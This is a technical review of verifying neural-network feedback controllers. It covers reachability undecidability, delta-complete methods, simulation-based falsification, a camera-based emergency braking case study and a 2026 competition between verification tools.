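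These guarantees don't limit how long refinement takes. Ratschan argues that well-designed systems are usually robust, so the cases without a guarantee rarely matter in practice. This is less reassuring for a trained network, which may bring the system very close to the unsafe set even though nobody designed it to. A margin of 0.0001 guarantees that refinement finishes, but by the formula above, it would take far longer than any time budget allows.

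### What no algorithm can decide

All of this assumes a fixed number of steps. Over an unlimited number, no algorithm can decide for every loop whether it reaches its target. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, using a plant that returns the network's command as the next state. The loop imitates a simple computer whose program can add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The state consists of the line number and the two counters, and a ReLU network with six hidden layers computes the next state. The loop reaches the target set exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can predict for every such program whether it will stop. The result holds even with only three state variables, whole-number weights and a single starting state.

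Failures are easier to establish than safety in such loops. For a ReLU network and a plant that follows one linear equation in each of several modes, Schilling and Zimmermann show how to check exactly whether any starting state reaches the target after a given number of steps. Repeating this check for one step, then two, and so on will eventually find any failure, but it will never end if the loop is safe.

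A fixed horizon doesn't remove the difficulty if the plant moves in continuous time. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, recall that reachability is undecidable even for simple classes of hybrid systems when time and mode changes are bounded. Platzer and Clarke (2007) show that for general nonlinear motion, even for one step of computing the reachable states, no procedure is guaranteed to finish whenever the answer is yes. The network is less of an obstacle, because according to *Verisig* (2018), which turns the controller into a hybrid system, reachability for the network alone is decidable with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

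### Allowing a small error

Gao and colleagues avoid undecidability by changing the question. The user chooses a tolerance $\delta$, and the algorithm returns one of two answers:

- "safe", which means that the exact system doesn't reach the unsafe set within the given limits on time and mode changes;
- "$\delta$-unsafe", which means that the system would reach it if every condition in its description were loosened by $\delta$.

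If both are true, the algorithm may return either. It always ends for any positive $\delta$ and almost any function that a computer can approximate to any required accuracy, including solutions of differential equations.

In the running example, when the unsafe set starts at 0.5, loosening the equations for the command and the plant raises the largest possible $x_1$ from 0 to $2\delta$, and loosening the requirement lowers the limit to $0.5 - \delta$. These values are equal at $\delta = 1/6$. "Safe" is the only correct answer when $\delta < 1/6$, and both "safe" and "$\delta$-unsafe" are correct when $\delta \geq 1/6$. If everything above 0 is unsafe, both answers are correct for every $\delta$, so the algorithm could return "$\delta$-unsafe" at any tolerance. With the weak controller, "$\delta$-unsafe" is the only correct answer.

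A "$\delta$-unsafe" result doesn't confirm a failure, because the exact system may be safe. Gao and colleagues argue that such a system should count as unsafe anyway, since real machines always deviate a little from their models. That is reasonable if $\delta$ is close to the size of those deviations, but less so if the user chose a large $\delta$ to save time.

Time is still a problem, because the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the state space and the required precision. In tests, the tool dReach took 135 seconds to analyze 23 mode changes in a heart model with eight modes, although the formula had 293 variables. Yet it failed to finish on a system of three short differential equations that another tool handled easily, because dReach's method of enclosing the solutions broke down.

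Recent work removes the need to choose $\delta$. In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) require claims to use strict inequalities and assumptions to use non-strict ones. Every true claim that some run reaches a target, even over unlimited time, then has a proof that a computer can find. A statement is robustly true, robustly false or undetermined, which matches the positive, negative and zero margins above. In a safety check, the theorem applies to runs that reach the unsafe set, so it helps to prove failures. For purely continuous motion, *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) gives a procedure that decides robust safety up to a time limit.

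These results depend on the definition of robustness. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) cites an earlier proof that reachability stays undecidable for hybrid systems that are robust in the sense that any run close enough to an accepted run is also accepted.

### What simulation saves

In a proof, simulated runs can only help avoid unnecessary cuts, because every starting point must still lie in a cell that the bounds prove safe. In the robot-arm test by Xiang and colleagues, the uniform grid had 128 cells per side, and the sample-guided algorithm needed only about three times 128 cells in total, so the narrow cells probably lay along a few curves in the two-dimensional input set. A similar saving with six inputs would reduce the number of cells from $128^6$ to $128^5$, which is still about 34 billion.

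Near misses also indicate how much computation a proof could need. If the smallest simulated margin falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the number of cells the formula gives for six state variables rises by a factor of a million. Making the bounds twice as tight halves $c$ and cuts the number of cells by a factor of 64, so a method with these tighter bounds could spend up to 64 times as long on each cell without increasing the total time.

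The largest savings come when the system fails and simulation finds a failure early, but the number of random runs this takes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If the failing starts fill a box whose sides are each a tenth as long as the starting set's, random sampling needs about 10 runs on average with one state variable and a million with six. A search that moves toward starts with smaller margins can need far fewer runs, but it does no better than random sampling where the margin is flat.

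## How many inconclusive cases do the combined methods settle?

To measure what simulation adds, researchers would have to run three versions of one tool on the same controllers with the same time limit. The first would only compute and refine bounds. The second would also search for failures by simulation and drop the failing cells before refining the rest. The third would use the simulated runs to decide what to refine. For each version, they would report the shares proved safe, confirmed failing and left undecided.

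Suppose the reachability tool alone left 40 per cent of cells undecided, adding a separate simulation search for failures reduced this to 15 per cent, and using the simulated runs to guide refinement reduced it to 5 per cent. The separate search would then have settled 25 per cent of all cells by finding failures, and guidance a further 10 per cent. A confirmed failure in one cell proves nothing about the others, so a separate search can raise the share of cells proved safe only by saving time.

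### Emergency braking from camera images

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give unusually complete counts for a car that must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state is the car's distance to the obstacle and its speed. A camera takes a 32-by-32-pixel image twenty times a second. One network estimates the distance from the image, and another turns that estimate and the true speed into a braking command between 0 and 1. The car starts up to 60 metres from the obstacle at up to 30 metres per second, and a grid divides these starting states into 10,000 cells.

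No verifier can bound the output of a real camera, so another network, called a surrogate, generates an image for each state. It also takes a few inputs called latents, which account for differences between images taken at the same state. A proof has to cover every latent value at every step. The greyscale version of the system uses a surrogate from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024). This surrogate is a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and its four latents have no direct physical meaning. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues trained a much smaller surrogate, which they call a stochastic world model. Its only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees.

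Their procedure sends each cell through up to five analyses:

1. Falsification simulates 5,000 random combinations of start and latents, followed by a more targeted search. If a run hits the obstacle and a recalculation in higher precision confirms it, the procedure marks the cell unsafe and stops working on it.
2. Forward analysis bounds the image, the distance estimate, the command and the next state, one step at a time.
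3. Adaptive refinement tightens the relaxations and divides the cell into up to 6 by 6 equal parts (12 by 12 for three difficult cells). Every part must pass.
4. Symbolic analysis bounds several steps together.
5. Backward analysis combines forward and backward sets, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* does for controllers that read the state directly.

The table shows how many cells each analysis settled. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.

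| Analysis | Verdict | Greyscale | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | unsafe | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | safe | 2,208 | 305 |
| Adaptive refinement | safe | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | safe | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | safe | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| None | undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | | 1,043 | 550 |

On the greyscale system, the verifier of Cai and colleagues had proved 2,669 cells safe, found failures in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. The new procedure settled all of the undecided cells, proving 3,867 safe and finding a failure in one. Simulation did almost nothing to settle these cells, because the earlier study had already found nearly every failure and nearly all the undecided cells needed proofs of safety.

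Cai and colleagues reported using 374 GPU-hours on unspecified hardware, so part of the improvement may come from extra computation. But the new procedure had settled more than 80 per cent of the cells after 160 GPU-hours, while the earlier one settled 61 per cent in total. Better bounds probably account for much of the difference.

### Cells that the network cannot affect

Many of these verdicts don't depend on the neural network. In Akinwande and colleagues' equations, the car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second with the brakes off and by 7.93 with full braking. From 10 metres per second, it needs about 20 metres to stop without braking and about 6.6 metres with full braking. At that speed, every start beyond 20 metres is safe and every start within 6.6 metres ends in a collision, whatever the network does.

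The same calculation for the whole grid gives about 3,780 cells that are safe under any command. Another 3,300 or so contain at least one start from which full braking can't prevent a collision. The network affects whether a cell is safe in only the remaining 2,900 or so of the 10,000.

The 3,780 cells are probably the ones that backward analysis settled in the greyscale system, since it settled 3,774. The new procedure's running time also supports this. Backward analysis settled all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved, and the new procedure needed less than 10 GPU-hours for them, or under 14 seconds each. That is too little time for most of them to have gone through a long series of failed attempts first. A check that ignored the images and allowed any command between 0 and 1 would prove such cells.

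If this reading is right, the totals for the greyscale system understate the progress, because the earlier verifier had proved no cell whose safety depends on the network, while the new procedure proved all 2,762 safe cells of that kind.

Akinwande and colleagues report settling over 80 per cent of the colour system's state space, but this overstates the result because the network has no influence in most of the settled cells. If it does have an influence in all 1,825 undecided cells, as seems likely, the procedure has settled just under 40 per cent of the cells where the network matters. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet fully analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells, and they estimate that the complete job would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

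The number of undecided cells also depends on the network that processes the images. In a separate test on the colour system, Akinwande and colleagues spent 10 GPU-hours on each of three such networks, starting with the same block of cells and moving to other undecided cells if time remained. They completed 120 proofs with a convolutional network, which processes an image in small patches. They completed 55 with a network of similar size and accuracy that uses attention, which relates all parts of the image to each other. With the larger attention network from the original benchmark, they completed only 10, although its distance estimates were more than twice as accurate. The colour results in the table use the convolutional network, so they don't cover the controller as Cai and colleagues released it.

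### What the failing cells show

Akinwande and colleagues report that uniform random sampling found most of the failing runs. The limits on braking explain why. In about 3,100 cells, every start leads to a collision even under full braking, so the first simulation fails. In less extreme cells, 5,000 random samples have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure that occurs for 0.06 per cent of the combinations of start and latents.

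The falsifier does much worse when a failure needs a particular sequence of images. The greyscale surrogate takes four new latent values at every step, or up to 952 values in a run of 238 steps. The effects of random values on the distance estimate mostly cancel out, whereas a dangerous sequence might have to push the estimate in the same direction every time. Later analyses proved that every greyscale cell the falsifier left open was safe, so it missed no failures in those cells. No such check exists yet for the colour system, so its unanalysed cells may contain failures that the falsifier missed.

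The procedure marks a whole cell unsafe after a single failing run. This keeps the region reported as safe sound, since it contains no cell with a known failure, but it makes the failing region too large. The boundary beyond which full braking can't prevent a collision crosses about 195 cells, and on average roughly half of each cell lies on the side where braking can still prevent one. The boundary for the actual controller must have a similar length, so the marking adds about 1 per cent of the starting set to the failing region, making that region about 3 per cent larger than it should be. The effect is small because the grid has 100 cells per side. It would be much larger on the coarser grids needed for systems with more state variables.

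An unsafe verdict means only that some start in the cell fails for some sequence of images. That same start may be safe in most conditions. In the colour system, the latent can take a new value at every step, so the model allows the sun to jump from the horizon to directly overhead in a twentieth of a second. The training images came from drives in which the sun stayed still. A safety proof that covers these jumps also covers a steady sun, but a collision that depends on them couldn't happen on a road. Replaying each failing run with the sun fixed would show which failures still occur.

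All these verdicts apply to the surrogate rather than to the camera. On a similarity score where 1 means identical images, the greyscale surrogate from Cai and colleagues scored 0.449 on simulated driving images, and the colour world model scored 0.823. The only complete set of verdicts is for the greyscale surrogate, whose images are less realistic. Akinwande and colleagues also compute the bounds used in the proofs in 32-bit arithmetic, and don't claim that they are sound against rounding errors in the software library that calculates them.

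### A competition between reachability tools

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of an annual friendly competition for tools that verify neural network controllers. The competition had four tools and 12 benchmark problems. Some problems have several controllers or starting speeds, which makes 23 instances in total. The counts below come from each tool's list of results.

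| Tool | Instances reported | Proved | Confirmed failing | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Tools that report fewer instances look better in the undecided column. JuliaReach, for example, has no entry for the harder of two robot navigation controllers, although Sasaki and colleagues say it couldn't verify that controller. Some proofs also cover only part of the problem. CORA proved the cart-and-pole balancing task only after reducing the range of every starting variable to 40 per cent of its original size, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the starting set by volume.

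The quadrotor is listed as undecided in JuliaReach's results, but the tool found a proof for a smaller starting set. In that set, each of the six variables that can differ between starts has a hundredth of its original range, so the proof covers a trillionth of the original volume. A verdict for "a smaller starting set" is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the set's size.

The results for immrax are hard to compare with the others because immrax assumes that the network acts continuously, while the other tools assume that it acts at regular intervals. Immrax found a violation in the single-pendulum problem, which the other three tools proved safe under their own model. For the rigid-body problem, the list of results shows a violation, but the accompanying text says that immrax verified the requirement, so one of the two must be wrong.

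Together, the tools settled 21 of the 23 instances, 14 by proof and seven by finding a failure. The two unsettled instances are the balancing task with its full starting set and a spacecraft docking task. In the docking task, simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but the computed sets grow too large for a proof. If it is safe, more simulations are unlikely to settle the case.

Three of the tools use simulation to find failures:

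- CORA simulates random runs first. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run as a reachability computation, so that rounding can't produce a false failure. Otherwise it attempts a proof.
- CROWN-Reach includes a falsifier based on sampling, alongside branch and bound on the starting set.
- JuliaReach computes a guaranteed enclosure of a run from one chosen start. For two failing problems, the start was simply the highest value of every variable.

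None of the descriptions mentions using simulated runs to guide refinement. When CROWN-Reach split the starting set, it did so evenly, into 640 cells for the harder navigation controller and 1,024 for the quadrotor. Its quadrotor proof took almost an hour, while CORA proved the same requirement in 33 seconds. The competition leaves open whether CROWN-Reach could have used simulated runs to choose a smaller set of cells.

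CORA confirmed its seven failures in about 13 seconds in total, whereas its 14 proofs took about 12 minutes. The organisers reused the benchmarks from 2025 and the verdicts hardly changed, so participants could know in advance which requirements fail. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a falsifier would find an unexpected failure. They do show that an undecided verdict often depends on the tool and its settings. CORA left a requirement for one double-pendulum controller undecided after 5.6 seconds, but CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 seconds with 225 cells, and JuliaReach in 14 minutes with 72.

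### Comparing the undecided shares

The next table sets these results beside the closed-loop studies from earlier sections, with all shares rounded to whole per cents.

| Method | Cases | Proved | Confirmed failing | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clavière and colleagues, ACAS Xu | starting set, by share | 90% | not searched for | 10% |
| Vinzent and colleagues, witness splitting | 27 planning problems | 52% | 22% | 26% |
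| CLIPPER, in *Closing the Loop* | 8 problems where the requirement holds | 75% | none exist | 25% |
| CORA, in the 2026 competition | 23 instances | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| Cai and colleagues, greyscale braking | 10,000 cells | 27% | 35% | 39% |
| Akinwande and colleagues, greyscale braking | 10,000 cells | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour braking | 10,000 cells | 47% | 35% | 18% |

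Only the two greyscale rows describe the same system and the same cells, and even they used different amounts of computing time. The other rows can't be ranked. The undecided share of a starting set depends on which starts the researchers include. In the braking example, allowing starts up to 120 metres away would have added many more cells that are safe under any command, so the undecided share would have fallen even though the proofs were no better. The undecided share of a set of problems depends on which problems the researchers choose, and an undecided problem may be almost proved or completely out of reach.

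The same tool can settle different shares of nominally the same benchmarks. CORA was inconclusive on the rigid body and the quadrotor in *Closing the Loop*, which used discrete-time plants. It proved both in the competition, which used continuous motion and let the CORA team tune the settings for each benchmark. Converting a plant to discrete time can also change the right answer. Two controllers for an actuated cart meet their requirement in continuous time but fail it in the discrete version.

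### No test without the falsifier

None of the closed-loop studies in the table includes an ablation that reruns the same tool without its falsifier. Akinwande and colleagues count the cells that each analysis settled, but in every case their procedure had already removed the failing cells. The ablations in *Closing the Loop* change the relaxation of the plant and the places where CLIPPER may cut. Vinzent and colleagues varied the refinement rule and the search order. The competition compares complete tools.

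For the greyscale braking system, the published figures at least limit what such a test could show. Without any way to confirm failures, the procedure would have left 3,464 cells undecided, or 35 per cent. But failures can also be confirmed without simulation, by checking whether a computed set lies entirely inside the unsafe set. That check could settle the roughly 3,100 cells where a collision is unavoidable from every starting point, even with full braking, so simulation may have been indispensable for only a few hundred cells.

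The falsifier may have helped more by saving time than by settling cells. The new procedure spent an average of 16 minutes on each cell that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. If it had spent as long on each failing cell before giving up, it would have used about 900 more GPU-hours, nearly doubling the total. The actual saving could be much smaller, because the bounds may fail immediately on a cell where every run crashes. Measuring the saving would require running the procedure without the falsifier.

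The studies provide even less evidence about guidance. In the braking procedure, the simulated runs determine which cells go on to the later analyses, but not how those analyses refine a cell. The sub-cells are equal in size whether the simulated margins in the cell are large or tiny. These results therefore don't show whether guidance would settle more cells.

The closest evidence comes from networks checked outside a control loop. On a set of 90 problems, Zhao and colleagues solved seven more when they attacked the simplified network throughout refinement than when they used attacks only to decide how far to simplify it. That comparison isolates the effect of one use of concrete inputs, but it includes no plant, and errors do not accumulate over time.

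The greyscale braking system would suit the missing test because every cell now has a verdict. Researchers could leave out the roughly 7,100 cells where braking limits alone decide the outcome or guarantee at least one failure, run the three versions of the tool on the other 2,900, and count how many proofs each finds in the same number of GPU-hours. Merely removing failing cells would help little, since only about 150 of the 2,900 contain failures. Any substantial difference would have to come from using the simulated runs to choose where to refine.
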